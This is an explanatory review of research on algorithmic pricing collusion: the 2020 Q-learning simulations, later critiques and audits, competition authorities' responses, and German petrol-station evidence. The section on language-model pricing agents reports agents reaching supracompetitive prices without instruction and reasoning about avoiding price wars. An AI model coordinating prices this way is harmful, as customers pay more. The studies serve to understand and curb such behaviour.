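# The influence of Sergio Pastorello's algorithmic collusion research on antitrust policy and empirical work

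## The 2020 simulations and how later tests have treated them

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), published in the *American Economic Review*, examines whether pricing software can learn by itself to keep prices high. Sergio Pastorello, an economist at the University of Bologna, wrote it with Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and Vincenzo Denicolò. They built simple learning programs and had them price competing products in a simulated market. The programs settled on prices well above the competitive level, although they exchanged no messages and nobody had told them to cooperate. Economists still disagree about what the result means.

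The paper lists its authors alphabetically, as economists usually do, and does not specify what each contributed. Pastorello and the same three colleagues also wrote a policy article, *Algorithmic Collusion* (2020), and a later note on how to interpret the simulations. His influence on this subject is therefore shared with them.

### Three routes to high prices

Tacit collusion means that rivals keep prices above the competitive level without any agreement or communication. Antitrust law mostly permits it. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade, and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements and concerted practices. Under both, a firm may watch a rival's price and respond to it independently. Calvano and colleagues give two reasons for this leniency. Experts have thought tacit collusion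 among human managers very hard to achieve, so tolerating it seemed to do little harm. A remedy is also hard to design, because a court can order firms to stop talking to each other but cannot easily order a firm to ignore what its competitors charge.

Software can lead to high prices in three ways, and the law treats them differently. First, competitors may agree on prices and then write code to carry out the agreement. In the Topkins case, a US prosecution over posters sold on Amazon, the seller had shown his will to collude before he wrote any code, so *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) classes such cases as explicit collusion. Second, competitors may share pricing software, with one vendor's program setting or recommending prices for several of them. The legal question is then whether the arrangement amounts to a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, an unlawful agreement among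 competitors that runs through a common third party. Third, each firm may run its own program, and the programs may learn tacit collusion without instruction from their owners. The 2020 paper studied only this third type, called autonomous algorithmic collusion.

The possibility depends on newer software that learns its own strategy by experiment. In the older revenue-management systems that airlines and hotels have long used, the programmer controls the strategic choices, as Calvano and Calzolari explain in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a post for the Oxford law faculty's blog.

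### The experiment

The baseline market has two firms. Each sells one product that costs 1 per unit to make, and in every period both set their prices at the same moment. Customers divide between the products by a logit formula, a standard one in empirical work on demand, which gives firm 1 the share

q₁ = exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

where the final 1 stands for the option of buying neither product. If each firm maximised its own profit in a single round, both would charge about 1.47. A single owner of both products would charge about 1.93. Any price above 1.47 is thus a supracompetitive price in this market. The programs choose among 15 evenly spaced prices that run from 1.43 to 1.97.

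Each program uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table of how profitable each action has proved in each situation. A situation here is the pair of prices that the two firms charged one period earlier, and the programs remember nothing older. That makes 225 situations with 15 possible prices in each, or 3,375 cells. After charging price a in situation s, earning profit π and arriving in a new situation s′, the program rewrites a single cell:

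new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × max Q(s′, a′)]

The learning rate α is the weight given to new experience, and the discount factor δ is how much a unit of profit next period counts today. In the paper's most closely examined experiment, α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95. The max term is the highest entry in the table for the next situation. Suppose the cell holds 6.00, the firm earns 0.34, and the highest entry for the next situation is 6.20. The bracket then equals 6.23, and the cell moves from 6.00 to 6.03. Because of the max term, a price that earns a high profit today but leads to low prices tomorrow can end up with a low entry.

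A program that always picked the highest entry would never try most of the table. So in period t the program picks a price at random with probability exp(−βt), and otherwise picks the one with the highest entry. At first it picks only at random. With β at 0.000004, the value in the same experiment, the chance of a random price is still about 67 percent after 100,000 periods and falls to about 2 percent after a million.

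Pastorello and his coauthors ran 1,000 sessions for each setting on a grid of 100 values of α by 100 values of β. A session ended when neither program's preferred price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 consecutive periods. Nearly all sessions met this condition, after about 400,000 to several million periods, which raises the question of whether real firms could wait that long.

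### What the programs learned

The authors measure the outcome by the profit gain, the share of the distance between competitive and monopoly profit that the algorithms achieve:

Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ)

Here π̄ is average profit per firm once play has settled, πᴺ is competitive profit and πᴹ is monopoly profit. *Artificial Collusion* (den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel 2022), a critique of the paper, puts πᴺ at 0.223 and πᴹ at 0.338. With those values, a gain of 85 percent means profits about 44 percent above the competitive level.

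Across the grid, the gain was between 70 and 90 percent. It was about 85 percent with two firms, 64 percent with three and 56 percent with four. Theory predicts this decline, but it looks slower than in experiments with people, where early studies rarely found tacit collusion among three sellers and almost never among four. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that some later human experiments came closer to the algorithms' results. Unequal costs and random swings in demand reduced the gain but did not eliminate it. Random entry and exit by one firm reduced it most, to a little under 60 percent.

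The authors count high prices as collusion only if a reward-punishment scheme supports them, meaning that rivals answer a price cut with lower prices, so that cutting does not pay. Without such a scheme, the programs might have kept prices high only because they had failed to learn that undercutting would earn them more. Earlier simulations had left this doubt because their programs raised prices even when they had no memory and so could not punish a price cut.

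The authors therefore removed the conditions that punishment depends on. Without memory, the programs lost most of the gain. When the programs were made short-sighted, with a discount factor of 0.35, the gain fell to 16 percent, and about 12 points of that could come from the coarse price menu alone. The authors also checked whether each program was responding as well as it could to the other. In about half the sessions of the representative experiment, both were, at least in the situations that arose once play had settled. The average loss from imperfect choices in those situations was 0.2 percent.

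The paper became famous for its next test, in which the authors let a session settle, then took control of one program for a single period and made it cut its price. When the settled price is 1.78, the most common one among sessions where both firms charged the same, the other program responds in the next period by cutting its price about 13 percent, to roughly 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. The program that deviated, now back in control of its own price, goes to about the same level. Both prices then climb back, usually within five to seven periods. Deviating reduces the program's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average. After small forced cuts, both prices fall below the forced price before they recover, which the authors found hard to reconcile with a system that merely drifts back to rest.

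### Is it punishment?

Den Boer and colleagues rebuilt the market with only two prices, the competitive one and the monopoly one. That leaves 256 possible pairs of strategies, few enough to check every one. Two kinds of equilibrium contain something like a reward and a punishment. Under grim trigger, a single low price ends cooperation for good. Under win-stay-lose-shift, both firms return to the high price after both charge the low one. Only about 43 percent of 1,000 simulations ended in either equilibrium. About 53 percent ended in pairs of strategies that were not an equilibrium, yet both firms charged the high price about 75 percent of the time. So a good part of the high pricing in this small market was not supported by a collusive equilibrium. They could not say whether the share is similar with 15 prices, because the number of strategy pairs there has 530 digits.

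Their sharper point is a counterexample involving the forced price cut. Firm 1 follows the rule "charge the high price unless I alone was low last period", and firm 2 follows the rule "charge the high price unless my rival alone was low". Both start high. If firm 1 is forced to go low once, both firms go low in the next period and then return to the high price. Firm 1 loses money unless it cares very little about the future. This is a simple version of the published pattern. But firm 1's rule doesn't respond to a cut by firm 2, which could undercut forever without being punished, so the two rules are not an equilibrium. One can add that forcing firm 2 to cut would have revealed this immediately. The example is a reason not to infer a scheme from one kind of deviation, but it doesn't show what a fuller set of deviations would reveal.

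They object to the profit gain as well. It counts profit only after play has settled, whereas a firm with a discount factor of 0.95 per period has almost no stake in anything beyond period 165. Within those early periods the programs price almost entirely at random, and random pricing happens to pay well here because the menu of 15 prices lies mostly above the competitive one. Nor is Q-learning an obvious choice for a firm that could pick something else. With a discount factor of 0.9999, a textbook algorithm called Exp3 earned 62 percent of the distance to monopoly profit when it played against Q-learning, which itself fell to 26 percent. Two Q-learners facing each other earned 49 percent each. (These figures count discounted profit from the first period on, so they are not profit gains in the 2020 sense.)

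*Management Science* published the critique online in June 2026, according to the Tinbergen Institute's announcement, *Study on autonomous algorithmic collusion as a threat to competition* (2026). The published version of *Artificial Collusion* still objects that Q-learning can reach collusive equilibria only on timescales that do not matter to the firm.

Pastorello and his co-authors have not answered this critique in print, though Denicolò commented on an early draft of it. Their 2023 note, *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023), responds instead to Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who had reported high prices from algorithms that had no memory or cared only about current profit. The note traces those prices to the way the algorithms explored. Asker and his co-authors had started their programs with unrealistically high entries in every cell,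 so a program found that each price earned less than expected and moved on to the next. Programs that explore this way can get stuck at high prices. With random exploration, memoryless programs in the same market learned to charge the lowest available price above cost. Programs with memory did much the same when they were impatient, but reached more than 80 percent of monopoly profit when they were patient. Calvano and his colleagues call high prices genuine collusion if a reward-punishment scheme sustains them, and spurious if the programs are merely missing a chance to earn more.

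This is a good answer to the charge that Q-learning raises prices whatever the circumstances. It is a weaker answer to den Boer and colleagues, because the note again identifies punishment by forcing a price cut and watching the response. Epivent and Lambin had also shown that the 2020 programs punish price rises as well as price cuts. On the note's closing page, the four authors maintain that this is still genuine collusion, since grim trigger also reacts to any departure, but they concede that it is puzzling that programs would learn this by trial and error.

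Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's October 2026 audit, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, centres on that puzzle. They trained 1,024 new pairs of programs in the 2020 market, then switched learning off and examined the finished tables. The high prices reappeared, with pairs settling on average two thirds of the way from the competitive to the monopoly price. When one program was forced to cut its price, the rival's price fell in 1,013 pairs, as in the 2020 simulations. But when one program was forced to *raise* its price to the monopoly level, the rival also cut its price in 960 pairs, to about 1.51, and the same recovery followed.

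The auditors give a mechanical explanation for why prices return. With learning off and a memory of one period, each of the 225 price pairs leads to exactly one next pair. In 914 of the 1,024 cases, every starting point led to the same final price pair or cycle, so prices had to return to it after any disturbance. This explains the return better than the initial dip, which makes a one-period price cut unprofitable. The auditors accept that the cut is usually unprofitable, as it was in 92 percent of their pairs.

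The auditors found a more profitable way to cheat, however. They computed the best possible plan against each frozen rival, allowing repeated deviations and accounting for the rival's reactions. This plan raised discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average, and at least one program stood to gain in all but one of the 1,024 pairs. This seems to contradict the 2020 finding that half the sessions were in equilibrium. The auditors suggest that the earlier check covered only single departures followed by a return to the program's own learned policy. The 2020 paper uses the term "best responses" but describes solving a system of linear equations, which fits their reading because finding a full best response is not a linear problem. Training also differed, but when the auditors trained five pairs, a very small sample, under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 percent.

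The price result has held up, as has a narrower claim about deterrence. Q-learning programs that train together in this market reach supracompetitive prices, and a single undercut followed by a return to normal usually loses money. The broader claim, that punishment sustains the prices, now looks doubtful. More likely, the programs stop experimenting before they find profitable deviations. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*, had drawn a similar conclusion from simulated battery operators, whose seeming collusion they attributed to imperfect exploration. Customers pay the high price either way, but the distinction matters for judging whether the behaviour is collusion in the economist's sense and for predicting what happens when a firm changes its software.

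The audit's results match the 2020 paper's on that last point. What the programs learn is largely specific to the partner they trained with. In the 2020 paper, the profit gain dropped from 85 to about 20 percent when settled programs were matched with new partners, though further learning restored much of it. In the audit, programs that had not trained together got only 13 percent of the way to the monopoly price with learning turned off.

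The 2020 simulations also did not compare algorithms directly with people. Werner (2025), in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*, did so by putting human sellers and self-learning algorithms in the same market. In markets with two firms, prices stayed level or rose as algorithms replaced people. In markets with three, algorithms weakened competition when most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

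### Pricing agents built on language models

Firms can now hand pricing to a language model with a few lines of instruction and no training period. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, still being revised in 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put such agents into the simulated market from 2020. The agents quickly reached supracompetitive prices without being told to collude, and small changes in the prompt's wording changed prices considerably. The agents' written plans often mentioned fear of a price war. When the researchers inserted such reasoning into the text, prices rose, according to the summary in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), so this reasoning appears to be part of the cause of the high prices.

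The tendency varies greatly between models. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) ran four cheap models in a four-firm version of the market, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination. When all four firms used the same model, the profit gain was 79 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24 percent for DeepSeek's Flash model. It was negative for GPT-5 nano, whose prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that customers left. After the first 30 periods, the Gemini and Claude agents retaliated against a new undercut with a price cut of their own only about one time in five, whereas a Q-learning program nearly always does. Lee kept the models' reasoning to a minimum, so stronger models may behave differently.

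Unlike Q-learning programs, language-model agents also respond to written instructions. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a plain instruction to avoid tacit collusion lowered prices almost to cost, below the competitive benchmark. That remedy may not work in other settings. In an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, which Lee summarises, agents chose quantities instead of prices, and a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion, while an outside enforcement mechanism did.

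## How scholars and competition authorities used the result

By 2020, when the paper was published, legal scholars had been warning for five years that pricing software could keep prices high without any agreement for a court to condemn. Several economists thought this was nearly impossible, because rivals who cannot talk to each other seldom manage to collude.

### The argument before the simulations

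*Sustainable and Unchallenged Algorithmic Tacit Collusion*, by the law professors Ariel Ezrachi of Oxford and Maurice Stucke of the University of Tennessee, gives the fullest version of the warning. Ezrachi and Stucke had distinguished four ways in which algorithms might help firms collude. Hardly anyone objected to the first two, in which software carries out a cartel's orders or a common vendor sets prices for several rivals. The other two were more controversial. In the third, managers might each decide, without contacting anyone, to install software that follows price rises and punishes discounts. In the fourth, self-learning software might come to behave this way although no manager had intended it.

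Much of their argument is about speed. Suppose petrol stations show their prices only at the pump, so an owner has to drive around town to see what rivals charge. A station that discounts then has some hours to win customers, and perhaps a reputation for low prices, before the others respond. If rivals use software that reads every price online and reacts at once, the station loses those hours and its reason to discount. Software also makes price rises safer. A firm can try a higher price for a few seconds and withdraw it if nobody follows, whereas before it might have announced the rise a month ahead and waited for a reaction.

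Ezrachi and Stucke expect algorithmic collusion only in markets with few sellers, similar products, visible prices and high barriers to entry. They argue that the law offers no remedy there, because American and European courts allow firms to keep prices high just by watching one another. Judge Richard Posner once thought it improbable that prices could stay above cost for long without explicit communication. In a 2015 case about text-message prices, he accepted that they could and wrote that the Sherman Act "imposes no duty on firms to compete vigorously."

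The economists Kai-Uwe Kühn and Steven Tadelis disagreed. In presentation slides that Ezrachi and Stucke quote, they wrote that coordination problems are "hard to solve without communication, even in simple static game." A repeated pricing game has many collusive outcomes, which differ in the price and in how the firms share the profit, and rivals that don't communicate have no obvious way to settle on the same one. Laboratory experiments seemed to support this, since groups of sellers who rarely colluded in silence colluded much more successfully once they could talk, even briefly. *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (Assad, Calvano and colleagues, 2021) reports the economist Ulrich Schwalbe's view that algorithms might collude in theory but would be unlikely to do so under the changing conditions of real markets.

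*Algorithmic Pricing* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2019), a policy survey by the same four authors as the simulations, sets out the sceptics' reasoning more exactly. Older pricing programs respond as profitably as they can to what rivals charged in the past. A theorem from 1990 shows that, in the usual pricing game, such programs generally end up at prices no higher than the competitive ones. They reach a collusive price only if somebody writes one in, together with a punishment for rivals who depart from it. The programmers at different firms then face the same coordination problem as managers, and would probably have to talk to each other to solve it. An investigator could look for their e-mails and for the incriminating lines of code. On this view, software makes collusion harder to achieve and, if anything, easier to detect.

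Ezrachi and Stucke reply that the sceptics' argument implies too much. If three or more firms can't collude silently, then any high parallel prices in such a market would be proof of secret talks, and courts could convict on the prices alone, which no court does. But judges may demand proof of an agreement merely because they are afraid of punishing innocent firms, so their demand is little guide to how often silent collusion occurs. Ezrachi and Stucke's observations from real markets are more useful. In 2012, for example, Chile made petrol stations post their prices on a government website, and margins rose by 10 percent on average. However, this is evidence about the effects of transparency, not about software that learns by itself. For their fourth scenario they had little more than a few computer simulations.

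### Which premise gave way

In June 2018, two years before the published article, Calvano and his three co-authors reported another simulation in the manuscript of their survey. Two Q-learning programs chose between a low and a high price. Each earned 1 per round if both charged the high price and 0.5 if both charged the low one. If only one charged the low price, it earned 1.25 and its rival earned 0.25. Averaged across 1,000 runs of a million rounds each, both programs charged the high price 63 percent of the time, and 82 percent of the time in the last 100,000 rounds. Earlier studies had mostly found collusion that was partial or that appeared in about 30 percent of cases.

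Ezrachi and Stucke immediately cited these preliminary results, along with a later extension to three programs, as evidence that authorities had reasonable grounds for concern. This early documented use of the research was partisan, because they had already been calling on researchers to build "incubators" for collusion like this one.

The simulations weaken the sceptics' inference that, because collusion needs coordination, somebody must have communicated or written it into the code. The owners of a learning program tell it only to maximise profit, yet the simulated programs reached high prices with two sellers and, in the published article, with three and four. Kühn and Tadelis may still be right in a narrower sense. If the recent audit is correct that punishment doesn't sustain these prices, the programs have not really coordinated on a collusive equilibrium. That distinction would do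 little to help an investigator, who would find high prices but no evidence of communication.

Schwalbe's doubt holds up much better. In the simulations, programs of the same kind learn alongside each other for hundreds of thousands of periods, in a market that either stays the same or varies in simple ways. Real competitors buy different software, feed it different data and replace it when they like. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion: A critical review*, makes a related criticism from computer science, that simple simulated markets let researchers use simple algorithms, which avoid many of the problems practitioners face. In an article for a consultancy, David Smith and Tadelis take a milder line than the slides did, calling it "empirically unclear" whether algorithmic pricing threatens or benefits competition.

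The legal scholar Thibault Schrepel raised a different kind of objection in *The Fundamental Unimportance of Algorithmic Collusion for Antitrust Law* (2020). According to the OECD's *Algorithmic Competition* (2023), he thinks the risk is overstated and that further research and enforcement effort may not be warranted. Calvano and colleagues count him among those who point to the small number of cases and believe that traditional tools can handle them. The OECD contrasts his view with that of Klein, who thinks the lack of cases is misleading and wants the subject to remain a priority (*Misunderstanding Algorithmic Collusion*, 2020).

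Klein's argument is more persuasive than Schrepel's, at least on autonomous algorithmic collusion. Authorities don't bring cases against lawful conduct, so we should expect no cases however common or rare it is. Schrepel's point is stronger as advice about budgets. An authority with few data scientists can assign them to conduct that it knows occurs and can already punish. Most of the algorithm cases that authorities have brought concern platforms that favour their own products.

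### What the authors wanted agencies to do

In the 2020 paper, the four authors wrote that their findings should "ring an alarm bell." In their policy articles they explain why, mostly by weighing the risk that a lenient rule on tacit collusion leaves some harmful conduct unpunished against the risk that a strict rule punishes some innocent firms. A lenient rule makes sense if tacit collusion is rare and outsiders cannot reliably recognise it from prices.

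Calvano and colleagues argued in the 2019 survey that learning algorithms may undermine the first of these conditions, so that lenient rules miss more collusion than they used to. In their 2020 article for Competition Policy International, they also questioned the second, because an agency that suspects collusion can demand the pricing program and test it in a simulated copy of the industry, which it could never do with a manager. They suggested that an agency could ask a firm to stop using an algorithm that has shown a strong tendency to collude, whereas a court can't make people forget how to collude. They did not propose treating firms as criminals, since a firm may not know what its program has learned.

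The idea of testing seems the most original part of this, but their own results show that it would be difficult. Programs in the 2020 simulations lost most of their extra profit when paired with programs they had not trained with. An agency that tested one firm's program alone, or against a stand-in, might therefore clear a program that colludes in practice. It would want the rivals' programs too, and probably some record of how the programs had learned.

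Their case that algorithms may collude more readily than people was weaker. They admitted that no clear evidence existed and argued by analogy that, because learning programs now far outplay humans at chess and Go, they may also come to outdo humans at collusion. However, a chess program improves by beating its opponent. A better pricing program might likewise earn more by exploiting a naive rival than by sharing high profits with it, as Exp3 did against Q-learning in den Boer and colleagues' comparison.

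Pastorello and his three co-authors were cautious throughout about changing the law. Their 2019 survey compares keeping current policy, approving algorithms before use (much as regulators approve drugs), and judging them afterwards by new legal standards. Ezrachi and Stucke had suggested testing algorithms in virtual markets, and the economist Joseph Harrington had proposed a blacklist of forbidden ones. The four replied that intervening before any harm normally suits markets where the failure is evident and costly, and they weren't sure that this was such a case. In 2020 they still found it "difficult to tell" whether policy should change.

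Their 2021 paper, written with seven other economists, adds a remedy that does not require a ruling against anyone. Assad and colleagues draw on simulations by three of the co-authors in which an online marketplace gives more exposure to sellers that cut their prices. This can curb collusion among the sellers' algorithms and also raise the marketplace's own profit. The remedy works only where a platform controls what buyers see, so it would not work for petrol stations. The group thought it was "too early to provide concrete policy recipes" on broader policy.

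In the law journal article *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, the economic analyst Sethi (2026) goes further than Pastorello and his three co-authors, arguing that algorithmic tacit collusion already belongs to the legal category of tacit agreement. Sethi writes that courts could tell firms to avoid anticompetitive algorithms without controlling prices or suppressing public price information. This is close to the remedy Pastorello and his co-authors had in mind, but it rests on a reading of the law that Ezrachi and Stucke did not share, despite their alarm.

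### The official record before publication

Competition authorities were concerned about algorithmic collusion before the simulations appeared. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries whose competition committee brings national authorities together, held a roundtable on algorithms and collusion in June 2017. In the background paper, Capobianco, Gonzaga and Nyeső (2017) asked whether agencies should revise the legal concepts of agreement and tacit collusion. They also warned, in a passage that Ezrachi and Stucke quote, that changes in digital markets "could make collusive strategies stable in virtually any market structure." Lawyers are the likelier influence at this stage, since the committee's papers included submissions by Ezrachi and Stucke and by the law professor Michal Gal. In hers, *Algorithmic-facilitated Coordination*, Gal (2017) listed Kühn and Tadelis as holding a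 different view, so the delegates could see that economists were divided.

Several authorities examined algorithmic collusion in 2018. Germany's Monopolies Commission recommended systematic investigation of markets with algorithmic pricing. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) published a working paper and the Canadian Competition Bureau a white paper, and the US Federal Trade Commission discussed the subject at length in its November hearings. None of them could have cited the article, which appeared in 2020. The CMA thought that algorithms might be the "last piece of the puzzle" in markets already prone to coordination. It still saw the most immediate risk in hub-and-spoke arrangements, as the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) records.

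The French and German authorities announced a joint study in June 2018, the same month that appears on the four authors' preliminary manuscript, and completed it in 2019. According to the OECD, they gave several reasons to doubt that algorithms would learn tacit collusion in practice: learning takes time and may mean long losses, markets keep changing, and firms and their algorithms differ. Schwalbe gives largely the same reasons. The CMA sounded more worried when it returned to the subject in January 2021. Assad and colleagues quote it as calling collusion "an increasingly significant risk" if complex pricing algorithms become widespread. The published article was available by then, but these second-hand accounts give the authorities' conclusions without the research behind them, so they do not establish that the simulations influenced either document.

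### The OECD's use of the paper in 2023

The clearest official use of the 2020 paper is in the OECD secretariat's background note for a second roundtable, in June 2023. The secretariat first reports that economists used to think algorithmic collusion was unlikely without explicit communication or in changing markets. It then cites the 2020 paper and two later Q-learning studies for the finding that algorithms can learn to set supracompetitive prices without communicating. Finally, it cites Den Boer and colleagues for the opposing view.

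The simulations changed what the OECD was willing to call possible, but not how it ranked the dangers. The secretariat describes the size of the threat from self-learning algorithms as "still disputed" and knows of no case of autonomous algorithmic collusion. It names shared pricing software as apparently the biggest threat, relying on the study of German petrol stations and on US lawsuits over hotel rooms and rents.

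In the note, the secretariat is more concerned about the law. Existing rules cover human agreements that software carries out, and the secretariat thinks they also cover firms that use the same supplier, but they may not cover programs that learn to collude on their own. Some respondents to a CMA consultation had pointed to the same gap. One proposal would widen the definition of an agreement so that it no longer requires communication. Gal suggests that a regulator could subsidise one supplier to run a "disruptive" low-price algorithm. Gal also suggests freezing the lowest-priced seller's price for a period, which would give the others a reason to undercut it.

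Emilio Calvano was an invited expert at the OECD's roundtable on algorithmic competition. The OECD's *Summary of Discussion of the Roundtable on Algorithmic Competition* (2023) does not name the 2020 paper, and it attributes his remarks only to him, so they are not evidence of Pastorello's views. Calvano said that learning algorithms can do harm both when they succeed at their task and when they fail at it, for instance by settling on prices that are too high. He also argued for the kind of testing that the four authors had proposed in 2020, in which investigators run real algorithms in artificial markets where they control the inputs.

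Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who runs an auditing firm, objected that an auditor needs to measure what an algorithm does to people but doesn't need to understand how it works, and that results from artificial markets might not carry over to real ones. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, wanted agencies to begin with an algorithm's specifications, such as its instructions and objectives. Such a review might expose a program written to collude, but for the programs in the 2020 study it would have shown only an instruction to maximise profit.

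Calvano did find some support. The Danish delegate called such experiments a useful alternative where an algorithm is too complex to reconstruct from its published prices. The CMA described a classification of auditing methods that includes empirical audits, which the OECD's summary calls "in line with Professor Calvano's proposals." But the CMA published the first version in 2021, so this looks more like agreement than influence.

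Nobody at the meeting had a settled legal answer. The EU delegation said it was still disputed whether autonomous collusion was viable, but that developers would probably achieve it soon. It thought firms that profit from such collusion should be liable, but that a "meeting of minds" is hard to find among programs. It raised the idea of holding firms liable for failing to supervise their algorithms. Calvano thought this useful and added that companies can hardly foresee what their algorithms will do. Norway suggested limiting how often firms may change prices. Australia replied that Perth had tried this with petrol, and that price cycles had become longer and prices higher than in regions without the rule.

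### Official statements since 2025

Two years later, the simulations received little attention in a note the OECD wrote at Canada's request for a 2025 meeting of G7 competition authorities. Its passage on autonomous learning does not name the 2020 paper and calls tacit collusion by algorithms a "hypothetical risk." The passage draws mainly on the CMA's 2018 work and the 2019 Franco-German study, and repeats the Franco-German study's reasons for doubt. It also reports that stakeholders consulted by Japan's competition authority in 2025 found parallel conduct by algorithms "somewhat unrealistic" because companies differ in their data, culture and the way their algorithms learn.

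The argument that learning is slow and costly already looks dated. It applies to Q-learning programs, which may need a million periods to learn, but not to the language-model agents of Fish and colleagues, which need no training phase. The argument based on differences between firms is stronger.

Canada's Competition Bureau took a somewhat firmer view. In its discussion paper *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), it wrote that research shows AI could facilitate tacit coordination by learning coordinated strategies without human instruction. This is essentially the 2020 paper's claim, but the Bureau named no study in that sentence, and by 2025 it could have meant many others. It made the point while discussing hub-and-spoke arrangements, so here too the concern arose in the context of shared software.

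On January 22, 2026, the Competition Bureau (2026) published a report on the views of more than 100 individuals and organisations that responded to its discussion paper. The law firm Blakes (2026) lists collusion among the anticompetitive practices that respondents raised, along with predatory price cuts and deceptive marketing. The Bureau had said in the discussion paper that it did not intend to make policy recommendations at that stage.

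## Evidence from real markets, beginning with German petrol stations

The OECD's concern about shared pricing software rests partly on a study of German petrol stations, which is also the best-known attempt to find the 2020 result outside a simulation. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu examined what happened to margins after stations began to use AI-based pricing software. Margins rose, but only at stations with local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station adopted the software. The researchers had no list of the stations that used it, so their result depends on how accurately they inferred which ones did.

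### Inferring who used the software

German stations must report every price change within a minute to a government unit, which passes the prices on to apps and websites. The four economists used these records for 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. To calculate each station's margin, they subtracted tax and the regional wholesale price from its average weekday price. The average margin was 8.3 cents a litre on a pump price of about 1.36 euros, according to a January 2021 version of the study.

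Trade publications suggested that the software became widely available in Germany in mid-2017. The economists expected a station to price differently once it adopted the software, so they measured how often each station changed its price, by how much, and how fast it responded to a rival. For each station and measure, they tested every week as a possible structural break, the statistical term for a point where behaviour changes, and kept the week where behaviour before and after differed most clearly.

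A break in one marker can have many causes, and 13,133 stations had a break in at least one. The economists therefore counted a station as an adopter only if two markers broke within four weeks of each other. That left 3,323 adopters, about a fifth of all stations, and over half of them changed in the spring or summer of 2017.

The changes were modest for software whose vendors promised "superhuman expertise". Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from six a day to nine. Those with a break in response time responded to a rival in 54 minutes instead of 64. A new manager or a simple hand-written rule could have done as much. The accepted version of the study, which Clark and Ershov (2023) summarise for Competition Policy International, uses better markers. It drops the size of price changes and adds the strength of a station's reaction to crude oil prices and to local weather.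 The date of the software's arrival is still uncertain. In a 2022 companion paper on the method, the same economists write that the software was "supposedly introduced in 2017".

### Why headquarters matter

Comparing adopters with other stations would be misleading because adopters were in denser areas, faced more competition, and may have had better managers. In the January 2021 version, a comparison that controls only for observable differences shows almost no effect of adoption on margins. The reported effects appear once the economists use an instrumental variable.

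An instrument makes adoption more likely but affects margins only through adoption, so it lets researchers set aside a station's own reasons for adopting. Here the instrument is the decision of the station's brand. Headquarters influence adoption by training staff and sometimes helping to pay for equipment, but they are unlikely to choose software because of conditions at one station. The economists could not observe the brands' decisions either, so they used the share of a brand's *other* stations that had adopted. A ten-percentage-point rise in this share increased a station's own chance of having adopted by about 6.5 points.

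The method's weak point is its assumption that headquarters affected margins only through the software. A brand that buys pricing software may decide at the same time to compete less aggressively, and the method would then attribute both effects to the software. The economists partly addressed this problem by using the quality of local broadband, which has little to do with a brand's strategy, as the instrument instead. They found similar and somewhat larger effects, but the broadband data were too coarse for the two-station markets, where the largest effects appear.

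### What happened to margins

The economists treated each postcode as a market. They counted the 2,094 stations that were alone in their postcode as monopolists. Another 1,307 postcodes had two stations. If the software only predicted demand or tracked wholesale costs better, monopolists should have gained from it too.

In the January 2021 version, adoption raised margins by 0.9 cents a litre, or about 11 percent, at stations with rivals. The estimate for monopolists was 0.3 cents with a standard error of 0.5 cents, so the data rule out neither zero effect nor one as large as 0.9 cents. The difference between the two groups is therefore weaker evidence than the phrase "only for non-monopoly stations" suggests.

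The two-station markets provide a sharper test. For market m in month t, the economists estimated

margin(m, t) = market effect + month effect + β₁ × (one station has adopted) + β₂ × (both have adopted) + controls

Here β₁ measures the effect when one station uses pricing software and a person sets prices at the other, and β₂ measures the effect when both use software. The instruments combine the two brands' adoption shares. If 30 percent of one brand's other stations and 40 percent of the other brand's have adopted, the instrument for "both" is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, and the instrument for "one" is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46.

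Margins did not change significantly when only one of a market's two stations adopted algorithmic pricing, but they rose by 3.2 cents a litre, or 38 percent, when both did. The standard error is 1.2 cents. The estimate is so imprecise because both stations adopted in only about 100 markets.

The percentages changed as the study developed. The 2020 working paper reported 9 percent for non-monopoly stations and 28 percent where both duopolists adopted. The published abstract describes the same pattern without percentages and extends it to markets with three stations. Clark and Ershov's summary of the accepted version gives about 15 percent for adopters overall and almost 40 percent where all stations in a small market adopt. Ershov gave 30 percent for such markets in a July 2024 webinar for the Marketing Science Institute.

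| Version | Effect of a station's adoption | Effect when all stations in a small market adopt |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 working paper | 9%, non-monopoly stations only | 28%, two stations |
| January 2021 version | 9% overall, 11% with rivals | 38%, two stations |
| Clark and Ershov, on the accepted version | about 15% overall | almost 40%, two or three stations |
| 2024 webinar | not given | 30%, two or three stations |

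Kevin Frick, an economist who cites the journal version, also puts the increase at "almost a third", so about 30 percent is the safer figure to quote for small markets.

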